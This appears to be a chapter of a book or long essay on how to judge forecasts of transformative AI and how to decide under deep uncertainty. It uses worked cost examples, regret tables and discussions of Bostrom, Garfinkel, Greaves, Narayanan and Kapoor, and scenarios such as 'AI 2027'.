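Marking predictions only as right or wrong can be misleading, as forecasts about mathematics show. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward, was 2054. *2025 in AI predictions* records another forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve one during 2025, and marks the prediction false. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one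 in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the September solution holds up, it came less than nine months after the period that forecaster gave and about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Yet the researchers would have scored better on the question of whether AI would solve one in 2025.

Todd's title is a little too strong. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of that year, but it reached 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a group shouldn't revise their views much after overshooting. People did underestimate what AI could do and what customers would pay for it, but Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

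### The revision of November 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their forecasts several times. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, but in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Revising in both directions isn't a fault in itself, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have revised their forecast that way.

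The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean a system so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The group also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

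An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did most to change their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the "AI 2027" story. If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up the development of AI, which is part of Good's feedback loop.

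But METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. The new forecasts also depend on a model that had failed an important test. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, it had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The forecasters kept the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and these had a median date of February 2027. When an event to which a model gave such a low probability seems to have happened, the model may be wrong about later events too. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

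The forecasters also used simpler methods, most of which extend recent trends and give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because several use figures from the same company. One relies on what that company's staff say about their own productivity.

### What sets the pace

People can accept most of these numbers and still reject the conclusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. They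 took the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it would lead to superintelligence. They also saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

There is good evidence for a gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than usual when the results are easy to check. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On ordinary work inside AI companies, the manageable length is two or three times shorter than usual. These figures imply a 40- to 60-fold difference in manageable task length between the two kinds of work. Most of the tests in the forecasts above are of the easily checked kind.

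The evidence about adoption is mixed. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Adoption therefore also exceeded expectations, though by much less than mathematics scores did. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people with short timelines underestimate how long physical work takes, as Kokotajlo had with chip factories. Kokotajlo replied that he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread through society.

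Ordinary growth statistics up to 2026 can't settle the matter. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also predicted no visible effect on world growth by then, so both views gave that outcome a high probability. These observations would separate them better:

- **The gap between kinds of task:** if AI improves at open-ended research as quickly as it has at problems with checkable answers, that favours the AI Futures Project. A gap that keeps widening favours Kapoor and his co-authors.
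- **Who does the research:** if leading companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2028 to keep up the pace, the November forecast was much too early.
- **Firms with the same AI:** if most gains go to firms that have reorganised their work, organisations are setting the pace. If firms gain soon after each new release without reorganising, ability is.

The opposite result on the second observation would be weaker evidence against Kapoor and his co-authors, because their main claim is about AI's effects on society. Hospitals and courts could still change slowly even if research inside an AI company became fully automatic. The evidence against their claim would be stronger if automated researchers soon ran companies and built factories without waiting for existing organisations.

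Even a forecast that clearly fails might not change people's minds much. Suppose one side sees a 50 per cent chance of AI that outperforms experts before 2028, the middle of the range in the November update, and the other side sees a 2 per cent chance. If such AI arrives by then, the odds favouring the first view rise by a factor of 25, but if it doesn't, they fall only by about half.

### Which errors would have misled a decision

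Errors about the speed of AI progress do the most harm to people who use a forecast to decide how long they can wait. A university might need five years to redesign its mathematics degree and want to finish before AI can solve major open problems. If it had relied on the researchers' forecast of 2054, it would have planned to start in 2049, more than twenty years after the event. By contrast, a government that needed four years to set up an inspection agency, and wanted it ready before the explosive phase of "AI 2027", had to start in April 2025 whether events kept pace with the scenario or moved at 65 per cent of its speed. The agency would have been late either way, though less so at the slower pace.

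Small errors in financial forecasts were mostly harmless. An investor who expected $90 billion of revenue by December and saw $100 billion in July would have made much the same investments. Todd's error about FrontierMath was more serious for people designing tests, because by September 2026 a test that had seemed likely to stay difficult until 2030 was nearly useless for comparing the best systems.

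A forecast that gets the direction wrong can waste effort even if its timing is good. A foundation that took the 2021 essay's account of propaganda literally might have spent its budget preparing for a divided internet and had little left for the AI agents that did arrive. But hardly anyone needed to know that agents would learn from coding problems instead of Diplomacy, except people whose choices depended on that detail, such as a safety researcher deciding in 2022 whether to study how AI lies in games or how it cheats on programming tests.

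## When a vague claim should change a decision

A claim about the future is decision-relevant if it can change which available option is best, or how much time or money it is worth spending to find out more. Even a vague claim can do this. For example, a warning that bus drivers may strike could be a good reason to buy a bicycle, even if no date is given. Precision alone does not make a claim relevant, since an exact forecast of the colour of next year's buses would not help anyone plan a journey to work. Claims about a singularity are nearly always vague, so we need a way to tell which of them are enough to act on.

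### One range and two prices

Suppose a government thinks AI might put most office workers out of a job within twenty years. Its advisers disagree about the probability, but all put it between 5 and 50 per cent. If the jobs disappear and the government has done nothing, the country will lose £100 billion. If the government has already built a system that retrains people and pays them in the meantime, the loss will be £60 billion. The system has no effect on whether the jobs disappear.

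If p is the probability and c is the cost of the system in billions, the expected losses are:

do nothing: 100p

prepare: c + 60p

Preparing is better whenever 40p is greater than c, so the break-even probability is c/40. That is 5 per cent if the system costs £2 billion and 25 per cent if it costs £10 billion.

| True probability | Do nothing | Prepare for £2 billion | Prepare for £10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
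| 5% | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 25% | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 32 | 40 |

If the system costs £2 billion, preparing and not preparing are equally good when the probability is 5 per cent, and preparing is better at any higher probability. The government should therefore build it, even if its advisers still disagree about where in the range the probability lies. If the system costs £10 billion, an adviser who believes the probability is 10 per cent and one who believes it is 40 per cent should make opposite recommendations, so the range is too wide to decide the question.

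The government needs to know roughly when the change might come, but not which company will build the AI or how the AI will work. A system that takes six years to build will save much less than £40 billion if the jobs disappear in three.

The calculation treats a certain loss of £1 billion and a 1 per cent chance of losing £100 billion as equally bad. But people who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss to avoid a ruinous one. A government with the same aversion to ruinous losses would prepare at somewhat lower probabilities.

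### What it is worth to find out

When a range of probabilities doesn't settle a choice, it may be worth paying to narrow it. Suppose the system costs £10 billion and the true probability is equally likely to be 5 or 50 per cent. The average is 27.5 per cent, just above the break-even point, so if the government has to choose now, it should prepare. Its expected loss would be 10 + 60 × 0.275, or £26.5 billion.

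If the government could learn the true probability before choosing, it would do nothing at 5 per cent and lose £5 billion on average, or prepare at 50 per cent and lose £40 billion. The average of those two losses is £22.5 billion, which is £4 billion less than if it chose without knowing. Research on the probability therefore can't be worth more than £4 billion to this government.

Real research is less reliable. A study that identifies the right figure 80 per cent of the time would be worth about £2.2 billion, but one that is right 55 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, even though it is better than a coin toss. If that study pointed to 5 per cent, the government would lower its best estimate only to a little over 25 per cent and would still build the system.

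Waiting for an answer can also be expensive. If delay would reduce the finished system's savings from £40 billion to less than £24 billion, the government should build now, even if it would learn the answer for certain by waiting.

If preparing costs £2 billion, research into the probability would be a waste of money, because the government would prepare whatever the research found.

### Bostrom on acting in the dark

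The government in the example knows what it stands to lose and how much preparing would help. In a real technological revolution, people might know neither. In *Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark*, Bostrom (2007) identified several reasons why such a change is hard to assess in its early stages. Nobody can predict its long-term effects, it is unclear what part human choices play in bringing it about, and it may alter culture and perhaps human nature as well as material conditions.

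A short companion piece, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), uses printing to show how hard prediction is. Johannes Gutenberg's press made it possible to mass-produce Bibles and helped bring about the Reformation, the scientific revolution and mass literacy. A few centuries later, printers used an improved version to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. An ethics committee in the 1440s could not have worked out the net effect of all this, and it's hard to see what further study would have helped.

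Changes in human nature cause a different problem, which better forecasting wouldn't solve. According to GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Technological Revolution*, earlier revolutions changed how people dealt with the natural world, whereas future ones might change memory, mood and mortality. If a treatment could make people content with whatever they have, most people might be horrified by the idea beforehand and delighted afterwards. Someone who foresaw both reactions perfectly would still have to decide which should count.

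Bostrom still saw value in assessment. He thought a comparison with past revolutions could show people which kinds of effect they tend to overlook, such as effects on culture, the balance of power between states, people's preferences, and population size and make-up. It might be most important to examine what further technologies a new technology would make possible. The comparison might also make people humbler about whether an individual or group can have a predictable good influence, and lead them to pay more attention to institutions, meaning the arrangements by which a society gathers information, decides on funding and regulation, and carries out those decisions.

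People can judge an institution by how it usually performs, without predicting each case it will deal with. Bostrom's discussion of *ad hominem* arguments, which are about the speaker instead of the claim, illustrates this. A scientist's funding and honesty are often relevant to whether we should believe her, and scientists rely on such clues all the time, but the rules of debate discourage people from bringing them up. Bostrom suggests the reason is experience, which has shown that debates without such a rule tend to turn into feuds. Nobody has comparable experience of institutions dealing with superhuman machines, so judgements about such institutions will be less secure.

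His advice about institutions also has limits, because better information is useful only if it could change someone's decision. In the worked example, an office that could tell the government in time whether the probability was 5 or 50 per cent would be worth up to £4 billion if the retraining system cost £10 billion, but nothing if it cost £2 billion.

*Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) later looked for directions of change and left concrete policies to further work. It listed considerations that deserve extra weight if superintelligence may be coming, grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process. A direction is often enough for someone who is currently doing nothing, but it is much less helpful to a government that already spends a billion pounds a year and wants to know whether to spend two billion.

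### Could an Englishman in 1780 have helped?

An event can be enormous without giving anyone a useful way to prepare for it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raised this objection with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. He agreed that the long-term future matters greatly and that AI would probably change the world as much as almost any technology. But he didn't think these points were enough to show that they should work on AI. The case for doing so also required leverage, meaning that action now could change the later outcome in a foreseeable direction.

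He asked them to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who foresees industrialization and wants it to go well, in a way that would still benefit people today. It is not clear that the Englishman could have done much. The same seems true of anyone present at the beginning of electricity, steel or the wheel.

In the worked example, leverage is the £40 billion that preparing saves. Suppose the retraining system has only an even chance of working. The expected saving if the jobs disappear is then £20 billion, and both break-even points double, to 10 per cent for the cheap system and 50 per cent for the expensive one. The advisers' range is then too wide to settle even the choice about the cheap system. Uncertainty about what would help can therefore hinder a decision as much as uncertainty about what will happen.

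However, Garfinkel set a demanding standard, since the Englishman's efforts had to have a foreseeable effect more than two centuries later. The Englishman could have done more for people in the nearer future. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. If he had foreseen mills full of small children, he could have campaigned for that law decades earlier, and success would have spared many of them whether or not it affected us. A government planning for the next twenty years faces this easier problem.

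Garfinkel also considered three ways in which work on AI might have very long-lasting effects:

- **Instability:** AI might make a war between great powers more likely. He found this plausible but barely researched, and he doubted that even a mid-sized war would matter much after many generations.
- **Lock-in:** people might make a decision about AI that later generations can't undo, much as the founders of the major religions shaped thousands of years of history. He found few examples of this, and fewer in which anyone could have known beforehand what would be good to lock in.
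- **Accidents:** a powerful system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend. He thought the published arguments relied too much on a single system suddenly becoming far more capable than all the others.

He found none of these arguments decisive, but he still favoured work on AI. He knew of no other cause that was very likely to improve the distant future, and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's safety and governance with the very long term in mind. Many more people have joined them since, so neglect is now a weaker reason to favour this work.

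Garfinkel was right that a change can be important without early observers being able to influence it. But the steam engine in 1780 may be a poor guide to other technologies. Hundreds of workshops could build and improve steam engines, so no one could control how they developed. Only a few governments could make atomic bombs, and inspectors can track uranium. A small number of companies train the most powerful AI systems, so while that lasts, AI is more like the bomb in this respect. We have to ask separately for each technology, and preferably for each proposed action, what an early observer could do.

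### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even an action with a clear immediate benefit will have countless later effects. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. A forum post with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, gives the argument roughly as follows. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, so we have no idea what reasons for action they give us. But an ethical theory must be able to guide us, so consequentialism is inadequate.

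The problem affects anyone who cares about consequences at all. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child will be born, who will do different things and have different descendants.

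There will be more of these descendants in each generation, so such effects won't die away as some philosophers have hoped. Greaves uses a random walk to show why the good and bad effects probably won't cancel out either, although others have hoped they would. If you toss a coin repeatedly, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, the total will be about 8 away from zero on average after 100 tosses, and about 80 after 10,000. Some of the tosses cancel, but the average distance from zero keeps growing.

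Greaves accepts that we therefore can't know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best, but we can still have a good reason to help her. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities add nothing to the difference in expected value, just as the expected total of the coin tosses is zero however many there are, so the foreseeable benefit to her is enough to decide the matter.

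Lenman objected to this kind of reasoning because it assumes that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. That principle leads to contradictions when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities, as we saw with the lists of ways humanity might survive. Greaves replies that these contradictions refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. Researchers who interpret medical trials rely on something like the principle, and few people refuse a doctor's advice for that reason. Her reply is convincing here because the stories come in matching pairs, so there is an obvious way to divide them up.

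She thinks it is harder to decide when we have particular reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The standard estimate of its value counts the young children whose lives it saves. But saving them also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments about whether the world has too many people or too few. Foreign money for healthcare might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. These arguments aren't each balanced by an equally strong opposite one.

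The retraining system has the same problem. It might keep the country calm enough to pass careful laws about AI. It might also lead companies to dismiss more workers sooner, because they expect someone else to look after them. If these side effects could be worth £50 billion in either direction, they could outweigh the £40 billion the system was meant to save.

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the government's set runs from 5 to 50 per cent and the system costs £10 billion. A liberal rule forbids an option only if another is better at every probability in the set, so the government may either prepare or do nothing. A restrictive rule forbids an option if another is better at even one probability in the set, so both choices are wrong. Under the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate which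 choice is permissible. None of these rules settles the choice, although under all three the government should prepare if the system costs only £1 billion.

A sceptic would tell the government to settle on one probability and act on it. If it thinks the estimates of 5 and 50 per cent are equally likely to be right, preparing is better by £1 billion on average. If it thinks the lower estimate has a 56 per cent chance of being right, doing nothing is slightly better. Nobody could explain why that chance should be 50 per cent rather than 56, so the choice would depend on a figure that no one could defend.

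But Greaves also notes that ordinary life is full of complex cases, where there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. People choose degrees, take jobs and have children under these conditions, and most manage without much distress. She leaves open how deep the problem is. A later note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

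If cluelessness is a reason to stop planning for a singularity, it is also a reason to stop planning a career, which is a good reply to anyone who raises the objection only against the singularity. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who picks the wrong degree usually finds out within a year or two and can switch. This is probably a reason to favour actions whose bad effects would show up early and could be undone. For example, a government can close a retraining system, but it may be unable to take back an AI system that it has allowed anyone to copy.

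### When there may be no range to start from

The government's advisers agreed on an estimate of 5 to 50 per cent, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify any such estimate for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

Insurers estimate risk from similar past cases. An estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers the insurer compares him with, and that is accurate enough for the insurer. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases. The extinction of animal species, for example, provides no information about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

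Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

She then has to rely on her own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave figures too small to see on the published graph.

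Narayanan and Kapoor show why we can't use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to trust about very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling reliably which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. The one who never goes below 1 per cent could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

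They also argue that a government must justify restrictions on people's freedom in terms that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess is not enough. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of nearer, better-defined events. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

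*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) disagrees, arguing that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful in policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a stake in the question. According to a summary posted with her essay, probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who is usually right. That is true of questions about AI progress over the next few years, but it doesn't answer the argument about very small probabilities.

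Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers made a better reply, that this is also a claim about an unprecedented event and so is also uncertain. The reader added that if policies should do some good when the risk is negligible, they should also do some good when it is high.

A government that declines to name a probability still relies on one, but people can't examine it. If the government rejects the £2 billion system, it is acting as though the chance of mass job losses is below 5 per cent, or as though the system wouldn't work. Bostrom (2009) argues more generally in *The Future of Humanity* that people's assumptions about the future already shape private and public decisions.

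Even a very wide range of estimates can settle some decisions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Suppose the government's advisers disagreed that much about job losses. Preparing would be worthwhile on every adviser's estimate if it cost less than £40 million, and on none if it cost more than £10 billion. Most serious proposals would probably fall between those prices, where the range would settle nothing. Such a range is therefore of some use, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it can't justify most expensive policies.

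Lohn thinks a single probability doesn't show how much of our uncertainty comes from ignorance. He gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6, if the unseen sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. You might estimate it as 1/3, but that number alone wouldn't show the range. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and would like experts on AI risk to be asked for both.

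The distinction matters most when we decide whether to find out more. If you had seen all six sides of a die and two of them had stars, your estimate would again be one in three, but you would have no more sides to check. With Lohn's die, seeing the hidden sides could move the estimate anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. If a bet is worth taking only when the chance of a star is above one in two, a bettor should decline it on either die, but with Lohn's die she might first pay to see the hidden sides.

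Extremely large stakes create a different danger, because they can make almost any precaution seem justified. Doubling every loss in the worked example would halve the break-even probability, and if the possible loss were practically infinite, almost any probability above zero would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs everything else. But someone could just as easily invent a tiny chance that the precaution itself causes the disaster. The calculation is useful only if there is evidence that supports the claim more than its opposite.

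The political argument is strongest against proposals for bans or restrictions, because the people who would lose from them can fairly demand reasons. It is much weaker against a cheap retraining system, which costs taxpayers money but forbids nothing. Because the argument is also about fairness, it would still apply to some restrictions even if the probabilities were reliable.

### A test for any vague claim

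Someone who hears a vague claim about the future can ask these questions:

1. **What are my options?** If the same one is best whether the claim is true or false, the claim doesn't matter to this decision.
2. **At what probability would I switch?** A rough figure is usually enough.
3. **Which side of that figure do the serious estimates fall on?** If they are all on one side, I can choose now.
4. **If they fall on both sides, could I learn enough in time to change my choice?** If not, more research won't help.
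5. **Why do I think the action would help?** It may do nothing, or make things worse.
6. **Is there better evidence for the claim than for its opposite?** If not, I am responding only to the size of the stakes.

A woman of thirty has read that money may be worthless after a singularity and is tempted to stop paying into her pension. She thinks the chance that money will become worthless is between 5 and 50 per cent. If she would otherwise be poor in old age, a pound saved now might be worth twice as much to her then as a pound spent today. Saving would then be at least as good as spending unless that chance is above 50 per cent, so she should keep paying in.

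If she already has a good pension, the extra pound might be worth only 1.2 times as much to her later as it is now. Her break-even point is then about 17 per cent, and the range doesn't settle whether she should save or spend. The fifth question might settle it, because spending the money now helps only if a singularity would make savings worthless. If the owners of machines and software received most of the income instead, her savings could be worth more than ever, and she might be unable to earn a wage to replace them.

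## Planning without a single forecast

The woman deciding about her pension could name a range of probabilities and say roughly what money would be worth to her. Groups often cannot do this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be. Arguments about a singularity usually involve all three problems.

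People who cannot predict the details of a singularity can look for a robust plan instead of the best plan for the most likely future. A robust plan does acceptably well in many futures and need not be the best in any of them.

### Three plans and three futures

Suppose a health service has to decide how many radiologists, the doctors who read scans, to train over the next ten years. Software might stall, help radiologists work faster, or replace them. The managers could train as many as usual, stop training them, or train doctors who also qualify in a second speciality. The total costs, in millions of pounds, would be:

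| Plan | Software stalls | Software helps | Software replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 100 | 130 | 200 |
| Stop training | 260 | 150 | 60 |
| Train in two specialities | 120 | 140 | 90 |

Training in two specialities is never the cheapest plan, but it does better when we compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the cheapest available plan. If software replaces radiologists, training as usual costs 200 and stopping costs 60, so training as usual has a regret of 140.

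| Plan | Software stalls | Software helps | Software replaces them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 0 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Stop training | 160 | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| Train in two specialities | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret, as a rule of thumb for people who have only a vague idea of the probabilities. Here that means training in two specialities.

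Probabilities still matter, though. If the first two futures are equally likely, training in two specialities is cheapest on average whenever the chance that software replaces radiologists is between about 12 and 71 per cent. The plan is robust because people with very different opinions can all accept it, but a manager who is sure the chance is only 5 per cent should train as usual.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that Savage's rule has faults. A single far-fetched future with an enormous loss can determine which plan the rule selects. Regret also measures a plan only against the available alternatives, so in a future where every plan is disastrous, the least disastrous one has zero regret.

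### Looking for the futures that break a plan

Lempert and colleagues tried a larger version of this method on the conflict between economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. They used a computer model to simulate futures that differed in factors such as the speed of economic growth, the cost of reducing pollution, and the amount of pollution nature could absorb. They preferred to include some implausible futures, because they could discard those later but could not test a plan against a future they had left out. They also scored every plan on four measures of human welfare, since people disagree about how much the environment and the poorer countries should count.

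They began with 16 fixed plans, each of which sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount in rich countries and a set amount in poor ones. Every plan failed badly in at least one possible future. Mild plans did too little when economies grew much faster than they became cleaner, and drastic plans wasted money when economies were becoming clean enough without them.

One of the mild plans did well in three futures modelled on a published set of scenarios, but failed when the researchers changed the assumptions slightly. Testing it against only those three futures would have made it look safe.

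The researchers then tried plans that adjust as events unfold. One required countries to keep pollution per unit of output from rising after 2010, whatever the cost. The researchers used a computer to search for futures in which this plan did badly, and found one where reducing pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the target ruined their economies. So they added an exception to create a plan called Safety Valve, which relaxed the target whenever meeting it would cost a region more than 1 per cent of its output.

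Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. In the worst future found, people were extremely vulnerable to pollution, but reducing it was so expensive that Safety Valve's exception let it grow, and epidemics followed. No available plan worked well in that future, though a stricter one would have led to much less harm.

The researchers brought in probabilities only at this point, asking how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before people should prefer the best alternative plan. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each future outside the group, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 18 per cent. The decision-makers would then have to agree only on whether the chance of this kind of failure was above or below that figure.

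Finally, they asked experts to think of surprises that would make the plan fail. The experts suggested a leap in clean technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing its ancestors valued. None of these changed the choice, but the leap in technology lowered the break-even figure to about 12 per cent. The researchers were sure their experts could have found more damaging surprises with more time.

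This is also the method's main weakness as a way to plan for a singularity. A computer can search only the kinds of future someone has programmed into it, and the experts could add only what they could imagine. If Vinge was right that superhuman minds would bring about changes nobody has thought of, no number of simulations will include them. A plan may still work in a future its makers never pictured, as savings help in many emergencies the saver did not foresee, but nobody can use the simulations to show that it will.

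### What a detailed story is good for

A simulation tests a plan against thousands of roughly sketched futures, while a scenario such as "AI 2027" describes one future in great detail. A scenario that detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

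Readers tend to think a story is more likely when it has more detail, because the detail makes it easier to picture. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

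In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites this experiment and calls the scenario a work of fiction. He supposes that its darker ending requires eight developments, gives each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous, and multiplies these to get a probability of about one in 26 billion.

That figure is far too low, because Marcus treats the eight developments as independent. A company whose AI was already excellent at AI research would be much more likely to solve the next technical problem. If each step had an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all eight happening would be about 17 per cent. Nobody knows the right numbers, but the choice between 5 and 80 per cent accounts for almost all of the difference between that result and "practically impossible".

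Neither calculation gives the overall probability of losing control of AI. Suppose five stories end that way, each has an 11 per cent chance, and no two can both happen. Each story is probably false, but the chance that one of them happens is 55 per cent. Marcus is right that the scenario does not weigh such alternatives, so readers cannot get a probability of losing control from it.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes the more precise criticism that the scenario repeatedly follows the most plausible next step. People who plan building work this way usually finish late, because some stage is almost certain to be delayed even though a delay at any particular stage is unlikely. This criticism applies more to the scenario's dates than to its direction, and events did later run behind its schedule.

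The best defence of detailed stories is that they can be useful without being probable. A fire drill may reveal that an emergency exit is locked, even though its organisers don't expect a fire to start at that particular place and time.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a story the group was drafting, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they recommended governments should do now. They also ask what a country that "wins the race" to advanced AI would do during its year in the lead, a question people can avoid while the plan is only a slogan.

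Details also help critics. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* is favourable to the scenario but questions its claim that the leading company would be improving its algorithms 50 per cent faster by early 2026. A vague claim such as "AI will speed up research" could not have been questioned so precisely. Marcus also risked being proved wrong when he predicted that AI agents able to help with AI research would remain demonstrations for years. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by late 2026 is evidence against his prediction.

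AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario can make the writers too confident, and that a story does not show which details they are sure of. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible scenarios. One reader added that the project's main test, whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests, will mislead anyone who applies it to leaders who act on ego or whim.

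Some planners write several stories instead of one. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. GO-Science, the government office that produced it, started from six critical uncertainties and left out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add policies and see what changes. Even two settings for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations. Testing a policy against the five stories may therefore reveal that it is bad but cannot show that it is safe, as with the mild pollution plan.

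### Acting before the evidence arrives

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that even good planners face, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example of the dilemma. In the mid-1920s only a few companies made the additive, and the American government could have stopped them fairly easily. Some doctors warned that the additive would poison the public, but they could not prove it. By the 1970s the evidence was much better, but millions of cars had engines designed for leaded fuel, and the United States took more than twenty years to remove it from ordinary cars. The early warnings show that the dilemma is a matter of degree,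 since people often know something before they know enough to persuade everyone.

Collingridge recommended choices that people could later correct easily. Another approach is to decide in advance what to do if a particular sign appears. Safety Valve worked this way, with the cost of reducing pollution as its trigger. Such a plan must specify an observable sign, the level that triggers action, the action to take and who must take it.

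The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose some dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to set up an inspection agency. The ability will double three times in that year, so the government has to start when the ability is at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to two months, the ability will reach that level after six months, six months before the agency is ready.

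The government could reduce this risk by drafting the law and training the inspectors in advance. It might then need only four months after the trigger. At the original pace, it could wait until the ability reached half the dangerous level, when it would have better evidence and be less likely to act on a false alarm.

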